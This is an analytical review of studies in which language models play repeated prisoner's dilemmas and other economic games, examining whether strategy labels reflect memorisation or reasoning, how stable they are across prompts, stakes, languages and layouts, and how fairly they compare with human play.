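| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

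When the game has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, it is likely enough to continue that cooperating with tit-for-tat or a grudger scores more than defecting. At 75 per cent, steady cooperation with either earns an expected 4 points, and defecting from the start earns about 5.3. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini's overall cooperation rate fell to 2.2 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 95.7 per cent. Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

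The missing entries mean that GPT-4o mini never defected first in that tournament, so it never had to react to its own unprovoked defection. Its 0.167 after CD apparently comes from six cases, since Payne and Alloui-Cros mention five retaliations. They ran each of these conditions only once, and the models are now a few generations old.

Payne and Alloui-Cros use these results and the written reasons to make three arguments against memorisation. The first is that the situations were new. Some opponents played partly at random, the games ended unpredictably, and nobody had published results for these models playing one another. This rules out a memorised sequence of moves but not a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, which gives a move for every history, including new ones. A model could also have recalled from the literature that cooperation breaks down when few future rounds are expected.

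Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that models with access to the same literature would have played alike if they had only been remembering it. But the companies presumably trained their models on different text and adjusted them differently afterwards, so one model might more readily produce "cooperation pays" and another "defect when the end is near". Payne and Alloui-Cros also suggest that the two models drew different lessons from the same literature. The fingerprints are good evidence that the models differ, but weak evidence about whether the difference lies in recall or in reasoning.

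Their last argument, that the models worked out what their opponents were doing, is the most persuasive. In one game Gemini identified that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, and correctly predicted that it would defect next. That prediction had to come from the history in the prompt, because a general lesson about tit-for-tat could not have supplied it. But Gemini then wrote that defecting was better whatever the opponent did, so it would have defected even if it had misread the pattern.

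Recall and reasoning can also occur in the same explanation. The Gemini model that expected four rounds justified its opening cooperation by describing tit-for-tat as highly effective in such games, and as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", which are Axelrod's terms. The model took its plan from this recalled advice, which seemed suitable because of a faulty calculation.

### Do the written reasons explain the moves?

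These arguments rely heavily on what the models wrote, so it matters whether the written reasons caused the moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros point out that the model writes its reason before its move, in one continuous text, and conclude that it reaches its decision by writing the reason. The order makes this possible but doesn't establish it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models settled on an answer early and the rest of their text had little effect on it.

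Payne and Alloui-Cros also report correlations between reasons and moves. Two language models coded a random tenth of the explanations for mentions of the game's length and of the opponent's likely behaviour. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time if the explanation discussed the opponent, and never if it didn't. This could be because thinking about the opponent leads to retaliation, or because a model that was going to retaliate anyway would naturally mention the defection when justifying its move. The coders also used different criteria for discussing the opponent. One counted only explicit guesses about its strategy, and the other counted any reference to its past moves.

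Mistakes offer better evidence, because when a model acts on a false statement it has written, the statement may have affected its move. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe an OpenAI model that cooperated after writing that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, although its opponent had just defected. They argue that the model would more likely have retaliated if the text had not affected its choice. One case is weak evidence, though, because GPT-4o mini cooperated after being exploited in 18.5 per cent of cases when the game had the same chance of ending. The miscalculating Gemini model is a somewhat stronger example. In the 75 per cent tournament, 146 coded explanations mentioned the game's length, and only that model's accompanied a decision to cooperate.

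The direct test of whether written reasoning affects a move is to change the text and see whether the move changes. A researcher could replace "4 rounds" with "1.33 rounds" in Gemini's explanation and let the model continue. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did something similar by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In the game they traced against the always-cooperate strategy, deleting the sentence that noted the opponent's steady cooperation altered the later sentences in which the belief settled. They also found that the answer about what to do typically became final only 98 per cent of the way through the reasoning. This model's written reasoning therefore probably contributes to the decision, even though the activations suggest that it leaves things out.

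### Disguised games and unfamiliar payoffs

Making the game harder to recognise can reduce the influence of recall. Neutral option names, such as the L and R that Pal and colleagues used, remove an obvious clue. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* goes further. Its prompt calls the options blue and yellow, omits the game's name and any mention of prison, and uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. But the colours and payoffs come from published experiments with people, so this version could also be in a model's training data.

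Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the clues from the prompt in stages. In their original version, two copies of the same model played fifty rounds with moves called Cooperate and Defect. When asked for a move without any reasoning, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024, cooperated in every round, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Deleting this statement, removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs made no difference. The constant cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words Cooperate and Defect.

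These models evidently did not follow the textbook advice to defect, even though the prompt included it. They weren't responding only to the payoffs either, because their choices changed with the labels while the payoffs stayed the same. An association with the word "Cooperate" explains the results better than a cooperative disposition does. However, the neutral labels did not reveal an ability to calculate. In 48 games with random payoffs, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium 42 per cent of the time, and Llama 3 70B never did.

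A stricter test changes the payoffs so that familiar behaviour becomes a mistake. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) altered a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more whatever the other player did, which made cooperation the best choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting at the end is common in the ordinary game, but it earned less here. Random error is unlikely to explain the result, because the model never defected earlier. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess defected in the last round in this way.

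The same study used the ultimatum game to measure more precisely what guided a model's choices. One player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but here the player who rejected an offer got 40 points, so any offer below 40 was worth refusing. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Its cut-off was close to a third of the total, the level below which people conventionally reject offers, rather than at 40. Only one of twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, had the correct cut-off. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points, so it followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern.

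The repeated prisoner's dilemma allows a similar test of whether a model relies on tit-for-tat's reputation. In Affonso's "harsh" game, which has a temptation payoff of 7, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns more than steady cooperation. A model that plays for points and works out the consequences should alternate, while one that repeats Axelrod's advice to be nice will cooperate and earn less. The experimenter would need to tell the model how the opponent plays, so that a wrong belief about the opponent could not produce the same result.

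Asking a model whether it recognises the game cannot replace changing the payoffs. Bin Tareaf asked models this separately from the games and found that their ability to name the experiment did not predict how they played. His models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may differ. Still, a model can evidently name the prisoner's dilemma without following the published advice about it. A model may also have learned to defect in the last round even if it fails to name the game.

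## Whether the label survives a change of prompt, stakes or language

A disposition has to hold across a stated range of situations, so a label from one prompt is evidence of a disposition only if other prompts produce it too. The moves can differ, because some changes give a sensible player a reason to play differently. A researcher has to know whether a change gave such a reason before drawing any conclusion from the result.

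### Changes that matter to the game

The chance of another round and the ratios between the payoffs both affect which strategy earns most. A player who cooperates with a grudger when the continuation probability is 0.9 and defects when it is 0.3 has the same aim in both cases, even if its label changes. Claude Sonnet 4 remained a Forgiver at every stopping probability that Pal and colleagues tried, but its label was stable only because its strategy did not respond to a change that should have mattered.

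Renaming or reordering the options, changing the prompt's layout or translating it does not change the game. If any of these changes the label, the label describes how the model plays under one particular prompt and is only weak evidence of how it plays in general.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives a player who maximises points no reason to change strategy. Cooperating with a grudger earns at least as many points on average as defecting if the continuation probability is at least (T − R)/(T − P), and a common factor cancels out of that fraction. The factor also cancels for a player who gives the opponent's points a fixed weight alongside their own.

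An added instruction is harder to classify, because it leaves the game alone and changes the player's goal.

### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral L-and-R prompt, then asked each model for fifty answers in each of the five memory-one situations. The table gives the nearest strategy name for each set of answers.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
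|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Near win-stay lose-shift | Grudger | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grudger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
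| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Near always defect | Near always defect | Near win-stay lose-shift | Grudger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Near always defect | Always defect | Between grudger and win-stay lose-shift | Grudger |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grudger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Between Forgiver and always cooperate | Forgiver |
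| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Between Forgiver and always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Near always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

The prompt "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" switched all five models to always defect, except that in the opening round GPT-5 still cooperated in 7 trials and Llama in 11. "Be a saint" switched four of them to always cooperate.

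The results rule out a disposition to cooperate that holds whatever the instructions are. They don't show what a model tends to do when nobody gives it a goal, because nearly all the added sentences supply one. Every request also carried a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, which encouraged obedience by saying "Follow specified goals". A model with dispositions of its own could produce the same table by obeying, just as a person who is cooperative by inclination might defect in a game for points if the organiser asked for it.

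Some of these goals permit several strategies. When told to maximise their own points, three models almost always defected, while GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating with a cooperative partner. Differences under such goals are better evidence about the models than anything they do when told to exploit.

However, those differences don't amount to a ranking from selfish to kind. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative answers, weighting the five situations equally. The percentages come from answers to set questions, so they aren't cooperation rates in a game.

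| Model | Four competitive sentences | No added sentence | Four cooperative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 45 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 71 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 | 31 | 76 | 79 |

Llama was the most cooperative model under the competitive sentences and the least cooperative under the cooperative ones. Its behaviour changed less than the other models' did. "Less responsive to added goals" describes Llama across the conditions in the table much better than any strategy name does.

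Llama's original label was especially fragile. The model was labelled "generous" because it cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after being exploited. Adding "do not exploit" to the prompt reduced that count to 4, and adding any one of the other eight sentences, including "Be a saint", reduced it to zero. A generous disposition should not disappear when the model is told to be a saint, so the generosity seems to have depended on the exact wording of the original prompt.

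"Play like a pro" comes closest to a sentence without a goal, although it hints at skill and perhaps at competition. It left four of Claude's five numbers unchanged. The fifth, cooperation after exploiting the other player, dropped from 50 trials to 5, which changed the label from Forgiver to win-stay lose-shift. This matters because the two strategies treat a player who always cooperates very differently after a single accidental defection.

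### Ten times the stakes

Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt in the same experiment. The payoffs were penalties that the agents had to keep low. Each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. They multiplied all four penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, with ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,800 games and 36,000 moves.

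All three models cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest. The share of always-defect labels fell from about 39 per cent to 18, while always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift became more common. GPT-4o's always-defect share fell from about 49 per cent to 21, and Mistral's changed by only a few points.

Huynh and colleagues compare this with an evolutionary model in which 100 players tend to copy the strategies of those who score better. In that model, the share of players who always defect rises from about 38 per cent at the lowest stakes to 97 per cent at the highest. They interpret the opposite trend in the language models as a sign of alignment training and of human habits in the training text.

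The contrast is much less informative than it looks, because the rise in the evolutionary model comes from an assumption about copying. Under the rule they use, the chance that one player copies another is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where β, the intensity of selection, stays at 0.1. Suppose one strategy does better by a point a round at the original stakes. The chance of copying it is then 52.5 per cent. With payoffs ten times smaller the chance is 50.2 per cent, close to a coin toss, and with payoffs ten times larger it is 73.1 per cent. Raising the stakes therefore has exactly the same effect as making players copy success more reliably. If β were 0.01 at the highest stakes, the model would predict the same shares there as at the original stakes. Backward induction doesn't predict a rise either, since it recommends defection in a game of ten announced rounds whatever the stakes.

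A points-maximiser has no reason to respond to the stakes, so the models' shift towards cooperation at higher stakes needs another explanation. A fixed preference for cooperation would produce the opposite shift. A player who valued cooperating at 1 point would cooperate with a cooperator at the lowest stakes, where defecting saves 0.2 points, and defect at the highest, where it saves 20. The models may treat large harms as serious and small ones as negligible, as people sometimes do.

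The models may also be responding to the numerals, since the penalties are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 at the lowest stakes and whole numbers at the others. The results of a follow-up with three small open-weight models fit this explanation at least as well as one based on stakes. Qwen3 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B played 3,600 games of thirty rounds, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation was highest at multipliers of 1 and 10, and at 100 and 1,000 it stopped rising and in some cases fell. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the stakes fixed and changing the unit, for example from 0.2 dollars to 20 cents.

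The statistical tests show that the shift is unlikely to be pure chance, but they overstate the certainty because they count an ambiguous record once for each of its labels and treat the two players in a game as independent. The effect is modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of the shift is better supported, because raw cooperation rates also rise and the always-defect share still falls in the researchers' separate hidden Markov analysis.

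### The same game in five languages

Language changed the labels too. The first three columns of the table pool the three larger models, and the last column gives the range across those models with all languages pooled. All figures are percentages of labels.

| Strategy | Lowest language | Highest language | Range between languages | Range between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 28 (English, French, Vietnamese) | 32 (Arabic, Chinese) | 4 | 10 |
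| Always defect | 22 (English) | 30 (Arabic) | 8 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 18 (Chinese) | 23 (English, Vietnamese) | 5 | 9 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 18 (Arabic) | 29 (French) | 11 | 4 |

Huynh and colleagues write that the effect of language rivals that of the choice of model. For these three models, that is true of only one of the four labels. The claim holds better for the small open-weight models, where always defect made up 34 per cent of labels in Arabic and 10 per cent in Vietnamese. That gap is wider than the one between the models with the highest and lowest shares of always defect.

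The researchers attribute the differences to "linguistic-cultural priming". Native speakers translated the templates, and back-translation served as a check, so gross errors are unlikely. But a model may follow instructions less reliably in some languages, which would change its play without any cultural influence.

### Personalities, option A and temperature

The prompt assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and the four possible pairings occurred equally often at each level of stakes and in each language, so the personalities can't by themselves produce a difference between conditions. But half the agents had a cooperative personality, so it is unsurprising that "always cooperate" kept 23 to 32 per cent of the labels at every level of stakes. Huynh and colleagues count this persistence among the main departures from the evolutionary prediction, although the players in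 that prediction have no such instruction. A language effect could still arise if the translated word for "selfish" is stronger in one language than in another. Running the games again without personalities would settle both points.

Option A always meant defection and option B cooperation. A model that tends to choose the first option would therefore appear to defect, and if that tendency is stronger in some languages, it would look like a cultural difference in cooperation. The researchers randomised which agent had which role, but this doesn't help, because A meant defection for both. Swapping the two letters in half the games would have easily removed the problem.

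The sampling temperature was 1.0 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.3 for Mistral, following each company's defaults. A lower temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. If a model's probability of cooperating rises from 85 to 95 per cent at temperature 1.0, the same change in its underlying preferences at 0.3 raises it from 99.7 per cent to almost 100, and an experimenter would see no difference. Near 50 per cent, the lower temperature magnifies the change instead, so a rise from 45 to 55 per cent becomes one from 34 to 66. Huynh and colleagues describe Mistral as "stubbornly invariant" to incentives. That may be true, but the temperature alone could hide or exaggerate a response. Each model's temperature stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the changes within GPT-4o or Claude.

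### The same persona in a different layout

Changing a prompt's layout should matter even less than changing its language, since the words can stay almost the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should test the effect of layout before drawing conclusions from simulated societies. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* gives fuller results. Both papers have the same four authors and nearly the same headline figures, so the second is not an independent replication.

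Both audits use ten-round games with the standard payoffs and thirty runs per condition. The prompt gives the model the persona of a strategic player who aims to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table of keys and values. Other conditions change the wording of the game (standard, moral or risk-related) or the way the prompt shows past rounds (a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics). The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when two copies of a model play each other. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons.

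| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph layout and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 62.0 to 88.3 points). Ye and colleagues report a difference of only about 1 point between these two layouts for DeepSeek. The 7.7 in the table is DeepSeek's largest gap between any two layouts.

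A bracketed figure is not evidence of stability. Gemini's 13.8 points is bracketed even though it is more than twice GPT-5.2's 6.2, which is significant, so Gemini's runs must have varied too much for thirty of them to show whether the change was real.

These audits report cooperation rates and scores without assigning strategy labels, but one result implies a label. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table layout than with the paragraph. A player earns 3 for cooperating with that opponent and 5 for defecting, so 2.00 is the largest difference possible. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the paragraph. With the bullet list it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, which corresponds to cooperating in 73 per cent of rounds. A researcher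 testing whether GPT-5.2 exploits cooperators could have concluded either that it does or that it doesn't, depending on the layout used.

The three versions may not mean the same thing. A goal on its own line may carry more emphasis than the same goal inside a paragraph, and a human reader might also take it more seriously. The persona tells the model to maximise its payoff, so the experiment may mainly measure how strictly the model follows that instruction. Even so, few researchers would think to mention the layout when they report a label.

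The measured instability depended on the opponent. For GPT-5.2, switching the prompt from a paragraph to bullets changed cooperation by 27.1 points on average against four fixed opponents, and by 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself. Claude's and Gemini's cooperation also changed more against copies, while DeepSeek's changed less. One would expect a larger change between players who retaliate, because one early defection caused by the layout then leads to many more. Of the fixed opponents, only tit-for-tat reacts to the model's moves, while always cooperate, always defect and the random player ignore them. A label that looks stable against opponents that don't react may not remain so when models play each other.

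### When the program can't read the answer

Changing the prompt's layout can affect whether the program can find a move in the model's reply. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* counts a reply as a defection if it is still unreadable after one retry. If one layout leads a model to answer in an unexpected form more often, the record will include more defections that the model never chose.

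Even one such error can sharply reduce cooperation. Suppose two copies of a model both play as grudgers with whole-game memory, and in round two the program can't read one player's answer and records it as a defection. The other player starts defecting in round three, and from round four both defect. Over ten rounds the two players make 4 cooperative moves out of 20, so one unreadable answer has cut cooperation from 100 to 20 per cent. Between two tit-for-tat players, the same error would cut it to 55 per cent.

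A coding error could therefore cause even a large drop in cooperation between two copies of a model. Games against an opponent that always cooperates are a better check, because a reply wrongly coded as a defection doesn't change that opponent's moves. Coding errors could explain GPT-5.2's constant defection with the table layout only if nearly every reply was unreadable, which is hard to believe.

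Leaving out unreadable trials, as Affonso does, avoids recording defections the model didn't make, but it can bias the result if a model tends to give unclear answers in the situations where it would defect. The safest course is to report the number of unreadable answers in each condition and calculate the result both with them excluded and with them counted as defections, to check whether the choice changes the label.

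### Irrelevant pictures

Images unrelated to the game can also affect the choices of models that accept them. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, showed six older models thirty generated images of kind or helpful behaviour and thirty of aggressive or selfish behaviour, and collected 200 decisions for each image. Five models defected more often with the aggressive or selfish images, while Llama 3.2 defected about 79 per cent of the time with both sets.

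The changes in play were fairly small, although the standardised effects look large. GPT-4o's defection rate rose only from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent, yet its effect size was 1.31, which is usually considered very large. The largest change was Pixtral-12B's rise from 63 to 73 per cent, which would not change any label. However, Pixtral defected only 37 per cent of the time with no image, so adding even a kind image affected it much more than switching from a kind image to an aggressive one.

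Asking Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral to reason step by step left no statistically detectable difference in defection between the two sets of images, but it also made both models defect more with each set. Qwen's defection rate with the kind images rose from 30 to 57 per cent. A prompt can make a model less sensitive to one irrelevant detail while also changing the behaviour the researcher wanted to measure.

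### What a test of stability needs

To test whether a label is stable, a researcher should keep the payoff ratios, the chance of another round, the stated goal, the amount of history and the opponent's rule the same throughout. The model version, the temperature and the rule for reading answers should also stay the same. Otherwise the label could change because the model had good reason to play differently, or because of a technical difference in how the test was run or scored.

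A test should vary the names and order of the options, the layout, the phrasing and the language, preferably all at once, because changing one feature at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a bullet list in Arabic. Random sampling keeps the number of trials manageable. In an early experiment with GPT-3.5, as Pal and colleagues describe it, Phelps and Russell wrote fifteen role descriptions and played each one under thirty randomly drawn combinations of incidental features, such as the labels of the actions and the pronoun for the partner. Fifty differently worded requests would reveal far more about stability than fifty copies of one request at temperature 0.

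The test also needs at least one change that should alter the model's behaviour. If a model is thought to reciprocate because doing so raises its payoff, the experimenter can lower the continuation probability below the threshold at which that holds and see whether cooperation falls. Without this check, a model that ignores the prompt would appear the most stable.

The report should give the label for every version of the prompt, along with the number of unreadable answers and the number of records that fit several labels. It should also state in advance how large a change would count as a failure, and show that the confidence interval excludes a change of that size. Thirty runs are not many for this purpose, because even if the label stays the same in all thirty, the true rate of change could be nearly 10 per cent.

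A label that fails in some conditions may still be useful if the claim names the conditions in which it holds. Ye and colleagues call a result "scope-limited" if it depends on something relevant to the claim, and "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on something irrelevant. "Cooperates when the game is likely to continue" is scope-limited, and is still a good description of a disposition. The audits found that GPT-5.2 cooperates when its persona is in a paragraph, which is implementation-sensitive and describes an effect of the prompt rather than a disposition.

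## Comparing models with people and predicting conduct in other tasks

Researchers use strategy labels to compare models with people, for example by saying that models are more cooperative. They also use them to predict that a model which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma will be trusting, fair or accommodating in other tasks. Even a label that stays the same under every change of wording may not support the comparison or the prediction.

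### How people play the repeated game

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that most people choose always defect, tit-for-tat or the grudger, but that their choices vary systematically with the payoffs and the continuation probability. In an earlier working paper, they reported that few people chose win-stay lose-shift, despite its good theoretical properties.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed twelve experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type played much the same way in every experiment, but their proportions changed with the game's parameters. Anyone claiming that a model plays "like a human" therefore has to specify which game the people were playing.

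People can cooperate at very different rates even when the payoffs and continuation probability are the same. Anwar and Georgalos recalculated the rates from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which people played one another. The players cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk, 79 per cent when they could chat before each game, and 90 per cent when they could chat before every round. A model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time is therefore more cooperative than the people who couldn't talk but less cooperative than those who could.

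Estimates of human strategies also depend on which candidate strategies are considered. For one treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 data, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of people played tit-for-tat. Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent played semi-grim, a partly random strategy that, after a round in which only one player defected, cooperates with the same probability whichever player it was. A model that plays tit-for-tat therefore matches most people by the first estimate but few by the second.

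### What a fair comparison has to match

The payoffs and the expected length of the game work together, so an experimenter can match them jointly. One way is to ask how confident a player must be that the partner will reciprocate. Suppose the partner is either a grudger or an unconditional defector, and the player is choosing between the same two strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 (in the order T, R, P, S) and a continuation probability of 0.8. The expected totals are:

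| | Partner is a grudger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play grudger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Compared with always defecting, playing grudger gains 45 points against a grudger and loses 17 against a defector. It is therefore the better choice if the probability of meeting a grudger is above 17/(45 + 17), or about 27 per cent. With the standard payoffs and the same continuation probability of 0.8, this threshold is 14 per cent. Lowering the continuation probability to 0.7 raises it to 27 per cent, so a model playing under those conditions faces roughly the same risk as these participants did.

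The opponent can affect cooperation rates even more than the payoffs do. In a 100-round game, a grudger cooperates throughout with a copy of itself, but for only about two rounds with a random player who cooperates half the time. If people play one another and a model plays a random program, the people and the model can have very different cooperation rates even if they follow the same strategy.

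Incentives are harder to match because a model can't be paid the way human participants are. Anwar and Georgalos paid 8 pence a point for one randomly chosen game, and participants earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee. An experimenter could instead give an unpaid human group the same stated goal as the model, which would at least show how much the money matters.

The people also gained experience from game to game, whereas the model started each game with no record of earlier ones. In the condition without chat, both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in people's first three games and 52 per cent in their last three. A comparison should therefore use people's first games, or show the model a history of earlier games.

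Researchers should use the same method and candidate strategies to estimate how models and people play. Comparing how players respond to a change can also be more informative than comparing their average cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the continuation probability or the reward for cooperation. People respond strongly to both, a large difference that matching averages at one setting would not have revealed.

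### The "nicer than humans" claim

Fontana and colleagues conclude that language models behave "at least as cooperatively as the typical human player". The title of their paper, *Nicer Than Humans*, overstates their results, because they found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people but describe Llama 3 as closer to people.

Their experiment meets few of the conditions for a fair comparison with people. The payoffs were standard, but the models played against programs that moved at random, for 100 rounds, a number announced in advance. In most experiments with people, the opponents are other people who react to what the player does. The models also had nothing at stake, and their strategy scores aren't comparable with estimates of the share of human players who use each strategy.

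The word "nicer" is especially questionable when the opponent plays at random, because cooperating then only loses points. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. This forgiveness could reflect generosity, or a failure to detect that the opponent's moves didn't depend on the model's. The results support a claim about how these two models played against unresponsive programs, but not a general ranking of models and people.

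*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still makes the general claim, calling models "surprisingly cooperative" and citing the same finding, although newer models vary too much for a single comparison with people to cover them all.

Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent in language models and compared them with an average of about 37 per cent for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. But his models mostly played ten rounds and could reward or punish their opponents, which people can't do in a single round. His figures also pool ten different games. His comparison for the final round is better matched. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds in games of known length, compared with 57 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the model was playing against fixed programs, some of which always cooperate.

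### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos come much closer to a fair comparison, because they had people and GPT-5.2 play the same games and estimated both sets of strategies in the same way. In their study, 180 people played the model, and another 54 played one another with chat before every round. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI chatbot or a person. The table gives the estimated strategy shares for the *people*, with two other measures below them, all as percentages.

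| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before each game | GPT-5.2, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Grudger | 40.0 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 28.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9.4 | 8.1 | 0 | 39.5 |
| Always cooperate | 5.6 | 13.7 | 40.1 | 14.6 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 4.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| Two-round punisher | 0 | 8.2 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
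| Participants' cooperation rate | 48.9 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 28.5 |

Without chat, the most common strategy labels for people were always defect and grudger, while tit-for-tat accounted for 90 per cent of GPT-5.2's play. The opening round gives the most direct comparison, because neither player has yet seen the other's moves. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 to 100 per cent of opening rounds, depending on the game's position in the sequence, while people cooperated in 50 to 65 per cent.

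Later rounds are harder to compare because people and GPT-5.2 faced different opponents. People played a partner that rarely defected first, while GPT-5.2 played people who often did. In games without chat where cooperation broke down, people defected first 99.6 per cent of the time.

The finding that people were more forgiving than GPT-5.2 compares figures that don't measure the same kind of forgiveness. GPT-5.2's punishments lasted 2.4 rounds on average without chat, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 rounds for people across the conditions. Judging by the percentages, though, GPT-5.2 started only about one of roughly 243 breakdowns without chat, and nearly all its defections in that condition came after the person had already defected. People in that condition were therefore mostly accepting retaliation for their own defections, which is different from forgiving an unprovoked one.

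One chat before each game raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent and nearly eliminated the always-defect strategy. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point more. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation in all three conditions, so the rise in opening cooperation came from the people.

Participants also seemed to treat the model differently from a person. When they could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common label for those playing a person, and always cooperate was the most common for those playing GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for unconditional cooperation is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in always cooperate between the two groups runs from −1 to 52 percentage points, and three strategies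 that retaliate (the grudger, win-stay lose-shift and the two-round punisher) account for 54 per cent of play with the model. GPT-5.2 also defected so rarely that participants had few chances to show whether they would retaliate.

The comparisons also involve a change of laboratory. The conditions with chat and an AI partner took place in Lancaster, while the condition without chat and the one with human partners took place in Birmingham. Differences between two groups of British students are unlikely to explain a 35-point rise in cooperation, but could plausibly explain the 8-point gap between AI and human partners. That gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games and was no longer statistically significant. Chat windows also lasted 120 seconds with the AI and 40 with a person.

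Nobody stated a tit-for-tat rule in any of the 932 coded sets of messages from the human pairs, although the strategy accounts for an estimated 39.5 per cent of play. People may play in a way that tit-for-tat describes well without having adopted it as a plan, which is another reason not to take the human labels too literally.

### Small open models and human data

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares five small open-weight models with the people in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and the 100 rounds match the human experiment. In the fixed-partner condition, two agents played the whole game and both could see its history. In the shuffled condition, one agent read in its prompt that its partner would keep changing, but it played the same agent throughout, and that agent had no memory.

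People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners, which makes sense because a player can't build up cooperation with someone who is about to leave. The models did not show the same drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent with changing partners. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent.

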